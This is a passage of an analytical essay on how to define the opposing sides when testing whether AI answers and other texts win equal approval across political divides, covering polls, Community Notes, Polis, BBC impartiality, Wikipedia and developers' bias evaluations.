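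The choice of partition probably matters more on some issues than on others. *Majority of Americans Continue To Say Abortion Should Be Legal* (Hartig, Cerda and Kallo, 2026) reports that 84% of Democrats but only 36% of Republicans say abortion should be legal in all or most cases. Party is a fair substitute for people's position on that issue, though dividing them by party would still shrink the approval gap by about half. Party is a poor substitute on the death penalty. Stray and colleagues know how participants described their ideology, so they could rescore the same ratings by ideology and see on which issues the winner changes.

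### Another question would create other sides

Answers to polls on vouchers can depend heavily on the wording. In Navigator Research's *Latest Report Card for Public Education*, 59% of Americans, including 37% of Republicans, strongly opposed vouchers when the pollster described them as "defunding public education and moving money to private schools instead". Only 28% were strongly opposed when the question was about creating a voucher programme to subsidise private school tuition. The first wording would be unsuitable for a fairness test, but it shows that many people's position depends on which consequence they have in mind.

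The sides also depend on which alternatives the question offers. *New poll finds majority favor LWOP over death penalty*, an article from a group that campaigns against the death penalty, reports an older Quinnipiac University poll. Voters backed the death penalty by 58% to 33% when they had no other option. When the pollster offered life without parole (LWOP), 51% chose that and 37% chose the death penalty. The choice of question also affects what the text needs to cover. If the sides are supporters of execution and supporters of life imprisonment, a text that never mentions life imprisonment leaves out one side's position.

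Even identically worded questions can produce different sides when one is asked online and the other by telephone. Oliphant and Cerda report that in August 2020, 49% of Democrats favoured the death penalty in Pew's online survey, but only 32% did in a telephone survey at almost the same time. Many of the Democrats whom an online study counts as supporters might have told an interviewer that they opposed it.

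In Stray and colleagues' materials, for example, the canonical question on student debt is about cancelling $10,000 for each borrower. The positions they list as shown to participants refer to cancelling college debt without giving an amount. Someone who would forgive $10,000 but not $100,000 might support the first proposal and oppose the second.

A further problem is that all ten prompts on an issue share the same two sides. The canonical question on child labour is whether to let teenagers in approved training programmes work longer hours and in jobs that were off limits. The writer of one Reddit prompt says child labour isn't necessarily bad, and asks why it is unethical to deny a starving child a job. A supporter of the training programmes might find that defence of child labour appalling. Stray and colleagues say their definition allows different sides for each prompt, which would solve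 this, but the study did not use it that way.

A verdict of maximum equal approval therefore holds only for the question used to sort readers into sides. Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that developers can only approximate neutrality, but that doing so is worthwhile. A tester could approach the canonical question in the same way. Asking each reader two or three versions of it would take seconds, and the tester could then group the same ratings by readers' answers to each version. If the same response wins under every version, the choice of question matters little.

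### Merged answers and readers without a firm view

Each of the two positions on abortion includes people with quite different views. The underlying poll question has four answers, and Hartig and colleagues found that 23% of Americans want abortion to be legal in all cases, 37% legal in most, 28% illegal in most and 11% illegal in all. Stray and colleagues merged these into "legal in all/most cases" and "illegal in all/most cases". Nearly two-thirds of Americans hold one of the two middle views, and some of them may have more in common with the middle group on the other side than with people on their own side who answered "all cases".

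Merging groups can hide strong disapproval. Suppose a response is approved of by 65% of people in each middle group, 40% of those who want abortion legal in all cases, and 30% of those who want it illegal in all cases. The approval rate is about 55% on both merged sides, so the response looks balanced and reasonably popular, but most people at both ends don't approve of it. The drop in conservatives' approval of balanced abortion responses might come mainly from one of the two groups on that side. The study can't show which, because participants could not say whether they meant all cases or most.

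Some people don't have a firm view. AP-NORC (2025), a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, used almost exactly the study's voucher wording but let people say that they neither favoured nor opposed the policy. A quarter chose that answer, 35% were in favour and 38% were opposed. AP-NORC also reports in *The public holds nuanced views on the role of religion* (2025) that between a quarter and a third of the public lack firm opinions on several school policies of this kind.

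Stray and colleagues cite this poll as a source for their voucher question but dropped the middle answer. Two other surveys they list, on diversity programmes and on taxing the wealthy, also had a middle answer. Participants in Stray and colleagues' study had to choose a side each time. If the undecided quarter had split evenly on vouchers, they would have made up about a quarter of each side.

Assigning people with no firm view to a side tends to make the sides look more alike. Suppose 60% of firm opponents of vouchers approve of a response, compared with 40% of firm supporters and 50% of people with no firm view. The gap between the firm groups is 20 points. If the undecided people are split equally between the sides and make up a quarter of each, the gap falls to 15. A slanted response may then look more balanced than it would if only people with firm views were counted.

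One reason to make people choose a side is that some who say "neither" lean one way, just as most political independents lean towards a party. A test that leaves them out ignores many of the people who might learn something from the response. But they may be less likely than committed supporters to notice when their side's argument is presented weakly. Then asking how strongly people hold their view would let the researchers keep everyone in the study and still report firm supporters and opponents separately. This would probably matter for vouchers, which, according to AP-NORC, 26% of adults strongly oppose and 19% strongly favour.

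Stray and colleagues acknowledge that an issue may have more than two major positions, and say their definition extends to larger numbers. They suggest finding those positions in public opinion data instead of choosing them by hand. The study tested only two sides on each of the 20 issues, so it provides no evidence that one response can win similar approval from three or more. With more sides, the formula for the gap between $s_1$ and $s_2$ would need to change, and a 150-word response would have less room for each side's case.

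## Sides inferred from how people rate and vote

Party labels and poll questions sort readers by what they say about themselves, but Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on the social network X, sorts people by how they rate notes. Contributors write these short notes to correct posts or add context, and other contributors rate each one as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, and it identifies those people from the ratings alone.

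Inferring sides from ratings and votes avoids several problems with declared sides. People don't have to name a party, so the tester doesn't have to decide which side leaners belong to. The tester also doesn't have to choose a standard question, whose wording could move people from one side to the other. Someone who calls themselves a moderate may still reject every text that criticises one party, and their ratings will show it. The sides also come from judgements of texts, which are what an endorsement test tries to measure.

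The procedure needs no list of parties, so X can use it in countries where American political labels mean little, but it needs a lot of ratings. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted X's basic model to public data from June 2026, covering 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes by 1.07 million people. Only 1,921 of those notes were in Greek script. The median Greek note had 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes. X had published 7.76% of the Greek notes and 10.85% of all notes, but the gap disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the number of ratings. The method seems to work in Greek, but too few people rate Greek notes.

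### The Community Notes equation

Twitter, as X was then called, began testing the programme in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, a paper by Twitter's own researchers, set out the model that X still builds on. It predicts how rater $u$ will rate note $n$:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. The global term $\mu$ reflects how generous raters are in general, and the rater term $i_u$ reflects how generous this rater is. The note term $i_n$ is the approval that remains after accounting for the other terms. The rater factor $f_u$ and the note factor $f_n$ are positions on a single line. Their product raises the predicted rating when they have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs.

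A computer adjusts all these numbers together until the predictions come close to the actual ratings. No one specifies what the line stands for. People end up close together or far apart on it depending on how similarly they rate the same notes.

The note term decides whether X publishes the note. Suppose one rater is at +1 and another at −1, and the global and rater terms are zero. If the first rater gives a note 1 and the second gives it 0, an exact fit requires $i_n + f_n = 1$ and $i_n - f_n = 0$, so the note term $i_n$ and the note factor $f_n$ are both 0.5.

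| Invented note | Rating at +1 | Rating at −1 | Note term | Note factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleases one side | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pleases both sides | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.05 |

With one rater on each side, an ordinary average would rank these notes the same way as the model. The model does better when one side outnumbers the other. If nine raters at +1 and one at −1 rate the notes as their sides did before, the first note's average rises to 0.9 and the second's to 0.79, so the average now ranks the divisive note higher. The note terms are still 0.5 and 0.75, so the model still ranks the second note higher.

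In this simple case, the note term is the average of the two sides' ratings, and the factor is half the gap between them. A note rated 1 by one side and 0.5 by the other would therefore also get a note term of 0.75, so a high note term does not require the equal approval that Stray and colleagues look for. The note term is also the approval the model predicts from a person at zero. The method therefore depends on an anchor, and the ratings may not show that a person at zero is neutral.

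### Why one side's approval is not enough

The equation can't determine the score of a note that only one side has rated. If five raters at +1 all give a note a rating of 1, a note term of 1 with a factor of 0 fits perfectly, but so does a note term of 0 with a factor of 1.

Wojcik and colleagues deal with this by adding a penalty for large values, a standard technique called regularisation. The computer minimises the squared errors in its predictions plus 0.15 times the squares of the three terms and 0.03 times the squares of the factors. Because the penalty on the terms is five times as heavy, this total is smallest when most of the approval is attributed to shared viewpoint. If the raters' positions are fixed and the other terms are still zero, the note term is about one-sixth and the factor about five-sixths. If five raters at −1 then also give the note 1, the note term rises almost to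 1 and the factor falls to zero.

The penalty thus makes the model treat a note's popularity as partisan until people from elsewhere on the line have rated it. This seems the right default for an endorsement test, although a fair text can fail because of who happened to read it.

### What X requires before it publishes a note

In the version that Wojcik and colleagues describe, a note becomes "helpful" when its note term is at least 0.40 and "not helpful" when it is −0.08 or less. Anything in between needs more ratings. These cut-offs can't be compared with the invented scores above, which left out the global and rater terms. According to Andreou and Sirivianos, the current system also requires the note's factor to be between −0.5 and 0.5, so X won't publish a note that leans too far either way, even if its note term is high.

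X has added a rule for rejecting notes that averages each side's ratings separately, as a party-based test would. Under *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), X's revision of the programme's technical guide, a note is "not helpful" if at least three people on each side of zero have rated it, its average rating on each side is at most 0.4, and the mean of those two averages is at most 0.3.

X also filters the rater pool. In the pilot, the model first gave each note a provisional verdict, then dropped raters whose early ratings matched these verdicts less than 66% of the time. This and a similar check on note writers removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings before the final calculation. The filter is meant to keep out careless or malicious raters. But it can also remove honest people who regularly dislike what the two sides agree on, and the remaining raters will then look more united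 than the original pool. A tester who used this step would need to report how the verdict changes without it.

### One line, fitted several times

Wojcik and colleagues used only one factor because they had little data. After they removed notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten, about 124,000 ratings remained. Adding a second factor reduced the error on ratings held back for testing only slightly, from 0.076 to 0.073, and made the results harder to interpret and reproduce. They expected to add factors as the programme grew.

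Andreou and Sirivianos report that X's documentation still justifies using a single factor by the risk of overfitting (mistaking chance patterns in the ratings for real ones). That reason is weaker now that there are more than a thousand times as many ratings, and they find that a second factor improves predictions. There is still a case for a single factor. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, point out that a typical rater scores fewer than 1% of all notes, so extra factors may pick up noise. They add that a single dimension explains over 83% of the variation in votes in the US Congress. But members of Congress vote under party pressure that people rating notes don't face.

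X fits the same one-factor model to different parts of the data instead of adding factors. The Core model uses ratings from places where the programme is well established, such as the United States. Expansion models add ratings from places where it started more recently, and Group models cover particular groups of contributors. A rater's position can therefore differ from one model to another.

Topic models do something similar for subjects. X's *Guide update for Topic Models* (2024) explains that X first sorts posts by listed words, such as the names of the footballers Messi and Ronaldo, then trains a classifier to find other posts on the same topic. X fits a separate line to the ratings on each topic. A topic model can only stop a note from being published. It does this when the note term on that topic is below 0.25 or the factor is larger than 0.5, provided at least five raters on each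 side have rated the note.

These models bring the sides closer to the issue-based ones that Stray and colleagues use, because a line fitted only to notes about education could separate people whom the general line puts together. But each line is fitted to far fewer ratings. X doesn't apply its rater filter to topic models, since filtering would remove too many ratings.

X still changes the procedure often. In November 2025 it began testing a new way of combining scores after critics complained that notes appear too slowly, according to a submission to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. Anyone reporting a result from such a system should say which version produced it.

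### Did the inferred sides match the parties?

In the pilot, the line evidently captured something related to party, even though the model chose notes without data on anyone's party. Wojcik and colleagues compared the model with Birdwatch's earlier rule, under which a note needed "helpful" ratings from 84% of its raters. In their survey of Twitter users in December 2021, Democrats found the model's notes about three percentage points more helpful than notes chosen by simpler methods, and Republicans found them about ten points more helpful.

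A second survey, in April 2022, found less equal approval between the sides. Nearly 80% of Democrats found the model's notes at least somewhat helpful, but only close to half of Republicans did, a gap of about 30 points. The notes would have come close to failing an endorsement test that required approval from half of each party. Part of the gap may come from which posts contributors chose to challenge, since Republicans may have agreed with more of the claims that the notes corrected. Despite the gap, people who saw a note were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading post, with no significant difference between the parties.

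*Birds of a feather don't fact-check each other* (Allen, Martel and Rand, 2022) studied how Birdwatch contributors treated political opponents. Contributors' partisanship predicted their judgements of posts and notes far better than the content did. They were more likely to call an opponent's post misleading and to rate an opponent's note unhelpful. This supports the idea that ratings reveal political sides, and shows why counting votes would mostly measure which side had cast more of them.

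Judgements made from partisan motives can still be right. MIT Sloan reports that professional fact-checkers looked at 57 of the posts that contributors had flagged, and at least one agreed with the contributors in 86% of cases. But one fact-checker's agreement is a weak test, and a contributor can be right about every post they flag while ignoring equally misleading posts from their own side.

Wojcik and colleagues worried that a rule requiring agreement across sides might work well on trivial topics and fail on contentious ones, though the pilot produced good notes on politics and health. By June 2026, X had published 27.2% of the notes about scams in Andreou and Sirivianos's data, but 7.4% of those about elections, 6.7% about immigration and 6.3% about Israel and Gaza. The notes on contentious topics may have been worse, but a tester who applied this rule to accounts of political disputes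 should still expect most of them to fail.

Goyal and colleagues list YouTube, TikTok and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, as other platforms that have taken up the idea. ISD, a research group that works on disinformation, reports in *The trust consensus paradox* that Meta built its version on X's open-source algorithm. Meta's version has replaced its professional fact-checkers in the United States, and the company's *Community Notes* page lists tests in 16 Latin American countries. X already uses the method to judge text written by AI. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the notes visible on X in the first three weeks of May 2026.

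People can also fake the behavior that the system uses to infer sides. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a Telegram channel whose owner asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note on one of his or her posts as unhelpful. The note had reached "helpful" status in about three hours and lost it after about a day. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal worked. The magazine's researchers found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another. People can lie about their party in a survey too, but a survey company chooses whom to invite, while Community Notes contributors choose which notes to rate.

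### Polis and its opinion groups

Polis, an open-source tool for large online discussions, infers sides from votes on short statements. Its developers began work in 2012, and people have since used it in thousands of conversations linked to policymaking, according to *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023). Participedia, an online encyclopedia of public participation, records that the developers released the code after requests from Taiwan's government, one of the tool's best-known users.

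Organisers choose a topic, such as school vouchers, and participants write statements about it, such as "Private schools that accept vouchers should have to admit every child who applies". The other participants can agree, disagree or pass. In *Polis*, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain how the software turns these votes into groups. It arranges the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, then uses principal component analysis to reduce the table to two dimensions. Each person becomes a point on a map, and people who vote alike are close together. A clustering algorithm then divides the points into groups. It tries several numbers of groups and keeps the one that separates the points most cleanly, so a conversation may end up with two sides or four.

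Polis then looks for statements that every group supports. If $A_g$ people in group $g$ agree with a statement and $V_g$ people in that group have voted on it, the consensus score is

$$C = \prod_g \frac{A_g + 1}{V_g + 2}$$

Each fraction is roughly the share of the group that agrees. The added 1 and 2 stop a handful of votes from counting too heavily, so a group whose only voter agrees scores two-thirds instead of 100%. The product sign means the groups' shares are multiplied.

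Suppose 900 people belong to one group and 100 to another, and everyone votes. If 90% of the large group and 20% of the small group agree with a statement, it has 83% support overall but a consensus score of only about 0.19. A statement with 70% support in both groups scores about 0.49. The small group can therefore give a low score to a statement that most participants like, a protection for minorities that Stray and colleagues also wanted. Scores are harder to compare between conversations with different numbers of groups, because 70% support in each of four groups gives only about 0.24.

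Polis participants vote on single statements, but an account of a dispute contains many. Both sides might accept every sentence in a textbook chapter and still object to what it leaves out. A tester could use Polis only to find the groups, then ask members of each group to rate the whole chapter.

### A line or a set of groups

A person's position on the Community Notes line shows how partisan they are as well as which side they are on. A mild partisan at 0.2 and a committed one at 0.9 are on the same side, but the model predicts that they will react differently to a slanted note. Wojcik and colleagues chose the line partly because it avoids the extra assumptions of clustering. Polis assigns everyone to a group, so two people who vote almost identically can end up in different groups. A clustering algorithm will also divide even a smooth spread of opinion into groups.

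Whether raters on X form two distinct sides depends on who is counted. Andreou and Sirivianos used a statistic that indicates two peaks when it exceeds 0.555. On the main line it was 0.378 for all raters, which suggests one broad mass in the middle, and 0.597 for those with at least 50 ratings, which suggests two sides. Much of that middle is an effect of the method's penalty, which pulls people with few ratings towards zero. A committed partisan who has just joined therefore looks like a centrist.

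Sorting people into groups works better than placing them along a line when they disagree about more than one thing. Some people oppose vouchers because they want the money to go to state schools, and others because they want the government out of education altogether. A line from support for vouchers to opposition would put these opponents together. Polis could place them in separate groups, but only if participants had submitted statements on which they disagreed, such as one about the government's role in education.

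Community Notes places a rater mainly by their ratings on many subjects, so its sides resemble ideologies. Polis groups people by their votes in one conversation, so the groups are closer to positions on an issue. One general dividing line, like party labels, would therefore suit an AI model that answers questions on many subjects, while the Polis approach seems better for a single chapter on the causes of a war.

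To infer sides, a tester needs many judgements from each person. In the study by Stray and colleagues, each participant rated only four AI answers, fewer than the ten that Wojcik and colleagues required before placing anyone on the line. A tester who wanted inferred sides would have to keep a panel of readers and have them rate other texts first.

### Sides without names

People in a party-based test know which side they are on because they chose it, whereas a Community Notes contributor is only given a number, the rater factor. Goyal and colleagues explain that the number's sign is arbitrary, since multiplying every rater factor and every note factor by −1 leaves all the predictions unchanged. An analyst can look at which notes each side likes and call one side the left, but that label is an interpretation added afterwards.

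X makes the code and the ratings public, so outsiders can re-estimate the positions. Andreou and Sirivianos did it in about three hours on one graphics processor. This helps researchers, but most contributors can't do it, and those who can will still get a number rather than a named side. A person who thinks a survey has misclassified them can say "I'm a Republican", but it is hard to see how someone could dispute a position of −0.4, except by saying that they disagree with people who rated the same notes as they did.

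The lack of names also makes a verdict harder to explain to the public. Readers can understand the claim "Most Democrats and most Republicans approved of this answer," and another pollster can check it with new people. But a Republican who reads "People who usually disagree approved of this answer" can't tell whether anyone like them was among those people.

Polis partly solves this problem by listing the statements that most distinguish each group from the rest, so participants can read them and decide whether a group represents their view. A tester who places raters on a line could similarly publish the texts that divided the two ends most sharply, and the party and issue positions of the raters at each end. The tester would have to ask some raters to declare those positions, which the method was designed to avoid. But the answers would be used only to describe the sides, and raters who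 preferred not to answer would still count.

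## Sides written down by experts, editors and developers

Surveys and rating systems need living people who are willing to take part, but experts can reconstruct the case of a side whose members are all dead. For example, a historian can read what manufacturers and cotton planters wrote during the nineteenth-century dispute over the US tariff, set out each side's case and check a textbook chapter against it.

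Writing the sides down also helps when the people who hold a view live abroad. Stuart Prebble, a programme maker, reviewed the range of opinion on the BBC for the BBC Trust (2013), which then oversaw the broadcaster. He thought many people would infer from its coverage that the BBC favoured gun control in the United States. Interviewers seemed to him to challenge opponents of gun control differently from supporters, and one presenter said the British were "bemused" by the case against it. A panel of British readers might not see the problem, since few of them would notice if that case were left out. Prebble stated the opponents' case in a few lines: in a country that already has tens of millions of guns, law-abiding people would give theirs up and criminals would keep theirs.

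Small groups are hard to survey too. If 2% of adults want the government out of schooling altogether, a survey of 500 people will include about ten of them. People who distrust institutions may not join a survey panel. An expert needs only one good statement of a group's position to write it down as a side.

Experts can also separate a serious position from a slogan such as "Vouchers defund public education." The argument behind that slogan is that a school loses money when a pupil leaves but still has to heat the same building and pay the same teachers. An answer that repeats the slogan may please opponents of vouchers while leaving out their best reason.

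The drawback is that nobody on either side has confirmed the description. An expert can misstate a position without noticing, and the ideological Turing test is meant to expose this kind of failure.

### The BBC's seesaw and wagon wheel

Broadcasters have long had to decide which positions deserve airtime. In 2007 the BBC Trust published *From Seesaw to Wagon Wheel*, a report by the television producer John Bridcut. Editors using the seesaw model balanced two opposites, such as left and right or employers and unions. Bridcut preferred the image of a wagon wheel with many spokes, because "one opinion is not necessarily the exact opposite of another" (quoted in Wahl-Jorgensen, Berry and colleagues, *Rethinking balance and impartiality in journalism*, 2017).

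The BBC incorporated the recommendations into its editorial policy. Under its guidelines, it should not knowingly leave out or under-represent any significant strand of thought. This commitment applies to the BBC's output as a whole over time, so one programme can cover what another left out. But someone who reads a single AI answer about vouchers does not see other answers that could cover what it left out.

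By 2013 the wagon wheel had become an awkward metaphor. Prebble remarked that the spokes were not evenly spaced or equally long, and that the axle was not always in the centre. An editor who accepts the metaphor knows to include more positions, but still has to decide which ones and how much time to give each. Parliament requires only "due" impartiality, which leaves that decision to the editor. Prebble added that using the word "due" means assuming that broadcasters and audiences agree on which views are too extreme to air.

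The BBC Trust commissioned Wahl-Jorgensen and colleagues to find out whether coverage had changed. They examined 500 stories on immigration, religion and Britain's relationship with the EU, about half from one month in 2007 and the rest from the same month in 2012. Politicians and their spokespeople rose from 49% to 55% of all sources, and from 65% to 79% in stories about the EU. The Conservative and Labour parties supplied 86% of the sources with a clear party affiliation in 2007 and 75% in 2012. One long story on migration quoted the immigration minister, then the opposition's spokesman, then a think tank that stressed the benefits and a pressure group that disputed them.

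Wahl-Jorgensen and colleagues conclude that the BBC failed to move beyond balancing two opposing sides. The BBC Trust interpreted the same research more favourably, pointing to a slight increase in the breadth of opinion and saying that programme makers were already following Bridcut's principles in 2007.

Counting sources can't fully settle this, because politicians from one party may hold several views. The UK Independence Party, which wanted Britain to leave the EU, supplied only four of the 281 party sources in 2012. But according to the BBC Trust's summary, politicians from other parties amply expressed views like that party's.

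There is better evidence of a gap in the BBC's earlier coverage of immigration. Prebble found that mainstream politicians had been reluctant to raise the subject despite widespread public concern, and that the BBC may have missed that concern because it relied on politicians. Editors who learn the sides from politicians will overlook a position that no leading politician wants to state, however many people hold it. An opinion poll could have revealed the concern about immigration, so a tester who relies on editors' lists should first compare them with surveys. The Cardiff University team behind the BBC research compared the views on immigration that were aired with those in the British Social Attitudes survey, and found that they broadly matched.

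### Wikipedia's rule of weight

Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy originally came close to an endorsement test. Editors were to present ideas and facts so that "both supporters and opponents can agree". According to the policy, some ideologues would accept only a forceful statement of their own view, so editors were to aim for text agreeable to "essentially rational people" who differ. Nobody surveyed such people, so editors had to imagine who they were and what they would accept.

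Under Wikipedia's *Neutrality does not mean relativism*, editors decide how much space to give a view by its prevalence in reliable sources, not by how many editors or members of the public hold it. They explain the majority view in enough detail for readers to see how a minority view differs. They leave out the views of tiny minorities, except in articles about those views, such as the one on the flat earth.

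This rule catches errors that an endorsement test misses. An editor following it would remove the flat-earth myth from an account of Columbus because historians reject it, even if no reader on either side objected. The rule also stops one side from vetoing a true statement by refusing to believe it.

Giving each side space in proportion to its share of expert writing works less well for questions of value. Suppose that four-fifths of academic articles on school vouchers oppose them, while the public is evenly divided. An editor who followed the articles would give opponents four times as much space as supporters. This could be reasonable in a paragraph on how vouchers affect test scores, which researchers can measure. But researchers have no special authority on whether parents' freedom to choose a school matters more than teaching children of all backgrounds together.

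Proportional weight also removes the protection that Stray and colleagues wanted to give smaller sides by counting both sides equally. It requires someone to decide which sources are reliable, and readers who distrust universities and the press are unlikely to accept a count of what those institutions publish.

### Two histories side by side

*Learning Each Other's Historical Narrative* (Adwan, Bar-On and Naveh, 2006) is a school textbook that prints an Israeli history on the left of each page and a Palestinian history of the same events on the right. Adwan, Bar-On and Naveh did not attempt a shared account. A blank column between the two histories is for pupils' own thoughts.

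Sami Adwan, a Palestinian professor of education, and Dan Bar-On, an Israeli psychologist, founded the Peace Research Institute in the Middle East, which ran the project. Their *Shared History Booklet Project* describes how far existing schoolbooks differed. Israeli books called the 1948 war the War of Independence and said it had created 600,000 to 700,000 Palestinian refugees. Palestinian books called it the Catastrophe and said it had created more than a million.

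Six Palestinian and six Israeli schoolteachers wrote the new accounts. Two history professors, one from each side, helped choose the teachers and advised them on writing a narrative, so the Californian newspaper J. Weekly is only partly right in reporting that the founders shunned experts and historians. The teachers were closer to ordinary members of each side than BBC editors are, but they weren't a random sample, since all of them were willing to meet the other side in Jerusalem during a violent conflict.

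The teachers held four three-day workshops between March 2002 and January 2003. Mixed groups chose three events: the Balfour Declaration of 1917 (in which Britain backed a Jewish national home in Palestine), the 1948 war, and the Palestinian uprising that began in 1987. The teachers drafted their accounts partly in these groups and partly with colleagues from their own side.

At the third workshop, everyone read both accounts in their own language. They asked whether the translation was precise, who a certain person was, and why the other side had described an event so briefly. Hardly anyone attacked the other side's account as illegitimate. Adwan and Bar-On think the teachers could accept that account because they felt secure about their own. The teachers then corrected their drafts and began a glossary of terms that the other side might not know.

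Each group of teachers therefore had to approve only its own column. This is much easier to achieve than the equal approval that Stray and colleagues look for, where each side rates the whole text. Officials judged the whole book and rejected it. According to The Forward's *Banned Textbook Offers a Lesson in Mideast Politics*, the Israeli and Palestinian education ministries both banned it, and almost all of the 2,000 printed copies ended up in a warehouse. The news agency JTA had reported that the Palestinian ministry approved the book for two schools near Jericho, so either the ministry changed its mind or one of the reports is wrong.

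The Jerusalem Post editorial *Truth over 'narrative'* supported the Israeli ban, saying that the book "presents falsehood as fact". It objected that the Palestinian account called Zionism an imperialist movement and accused Israel of intentionally expelling Palestinians in 1948. It argued that if such claims count as a legitimate narrative, Holocaust denial might be next.

The general point is sound, because a side's approval of its own history is not evidence that the history is true. The examples are weaker, since historians still dispute how far the expulsions of 1948 were planned. Such a book could add notes on which statements historians reject and which they dispute. Adwan and his co-authors left that work to teachers and pupils, and gave pupils a blank column to write in.

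Shoshana Steinberg, a psychologist on the project, told The Forward that pupils who tried the book became even more confident that their own side's narrative was right. *Looking at their side of the conflict* (2014) reports a more systematic comparison, in which 176 Jewish and Arab participants in Israel learned history in one of three ways. Interest in the other side's perspective fell among those taught a single authoritative narrative and rose among those taught both narratives with empathy, especially among Arab participants.

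The same two-sided teaching made Jewish participants see their own side as less responsible for the conflict, while critical analysis of conflicting sources made them see it as more responsible. Arab participants reacted the opposite way. Giving two accounts equal space therefore doesn't guarantee they will affect both sides equally.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI write the sides

AI developers want to score thousands of answers quickly, and recruiting readers from every side is slow. An evaluation Anthropic published in November 2025 used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair ask for the same kind of help from opposing positions, such as an argument for Democratic healthcare policy and one for Republican policy. Some pairs ask for essays, and others ask for stories or jokes.

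Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded the two responses together on whether they were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Newer models have since overtaken all six. Anthropic separately measured how often responses acknowledged opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 did so most often, but in only 46% of responses. A model can therefore score well for even-handedness by writing equally one-sided essays for both sides. That is reasonable when a user asks for a persuasive essay, but it makes the score a poor measure of how the model answers someone who simply asks whether vouchers are a good idea.

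OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. The topics come from the platforms of the main US parties and from cultural issues such as parenting. Each topic has five questions: one neutral, two from the liberal side and two from the conservative side. Each side has one mildly slanted question and one emotionally charged one. OpenAI's own GPT-5 thinking model scored the responses from 0 (no bias) to 1, checking for five faults, including covering only one side, presenting political opinions as the model's own, and amplifying the user's slant.

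As of October 2025, the older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to show what it considers objective did not score zero. The company estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in ordinary use show signs of political bias, a share that is low partly because slanted political questions are rare.

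Neither company reports asking liberals and conservatives to judge the answers. A high score from Anthropic's grader means that it rated two responses as comparable. Republicans and Democrats might still find their own side's essay weak.

When Anthropic tested its grader against others, GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of even-handedness judgements, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. The company concludes that models are more consistent than people. But models trained on much the same text may share a mistaken idea of what conservatives believe, in which case they would agree and still be wrong. Some of the disagreement among people may also be informative, if graders from different sides noticed different omissions.

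The two models applied different standards of fairness. In an appendix, Anthropic reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response only acknowledged that the issue was complex and that people disagree. Claude marked such pairs as failures. Claude's stricter standard seems better for an endorsement test, because a supporter of vouchers who asked for the case in favour would not have received it.

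OpenAI's liberal and conservative prompts don't always mirror each other. One mildly liberal question is about why conservatives oppose immigrants coming across the southern border, while its conservative counterpart is about the biggest costs of an open border. The first concerns opponents' motives and the second a policy's effects. OpenAI found that charged liberal prompts pulled its models away from objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. The difference may come from the models, or the liberal prompts may have been more extreme. OpenAI could find out by asking people on each side how typical and how heated the prompts are.

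Human ratings only partly match the developers' scores. Google's models did best with Anthropic's grader and with the partisans in the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall. But Grok 4 came second in Anthropic's test, while respondents to Hall's late-summer 2025 survey rated Grok the most slanted major model. Llama 4 scored by far the lowest with Anthropic's grader, but its approval gap in the study by Stray and colleagues was about the same as GPT-5.4's.

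These tests used different prompts and possibly different versions of the models, so the results don't refute each other. But they show that a developer can't use a good score from a model grader to predict what partisans will think.

### The Washington Post test and the 30% rule

People may also dispute whether anyone holds a position that an expert has written down. The Washington Post's chatbot test of June 2026 set off such a dispute. A reporter recorded whether six models' answers to 30 questions gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43%, Grok 4.3 in 40% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 7%. The figure was 50% for Arya, which the social media company Gab advertises as conservative.

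The LessWrong rerun of this test criticised the Post for assigning fringe views to the right. When asking whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources, the Post treated "yes" as the right-leaning answer. In other questions, it attributed to the right the views that Russia is an ally, that labour unions should be banned and that America needs authoritarian rule. Most conservatives reject these positions, so a model that argues only against conquest is not leaving out their case.

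The Post's scoring still gives credit for stating such positions. The Decoder notes that only Gemini offered an argument for conquest, saying it could strengthen the US economy. An answer counted as balanced if it gave arguments on both sides, whether or not anyone needed to hear the second argument.

The LessWrong author proposed a rule for admitting questions. If $d$ is the share of Democrats who favour the left-leaning answer and $r$ is the share of Republicans who favour the right-leaning answer, the test includes a question only if

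$$\min(d, r) \ge 0.30$$

By Pew's figures, the death penalty and abortion both pass easily.

The author had already changed the instructions before applying this rule, so only the last step in the table shows the rule's effect. The percentages are the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments.

| Version of the test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun with the Post's instructions | about 80% | 38% |
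| Without the 30-word limit | 62% | 17% |
| Without any of the Post's standing instructions | 34% | 9% |
| Also without questions that fail the 30% rule | 16% | 0% |

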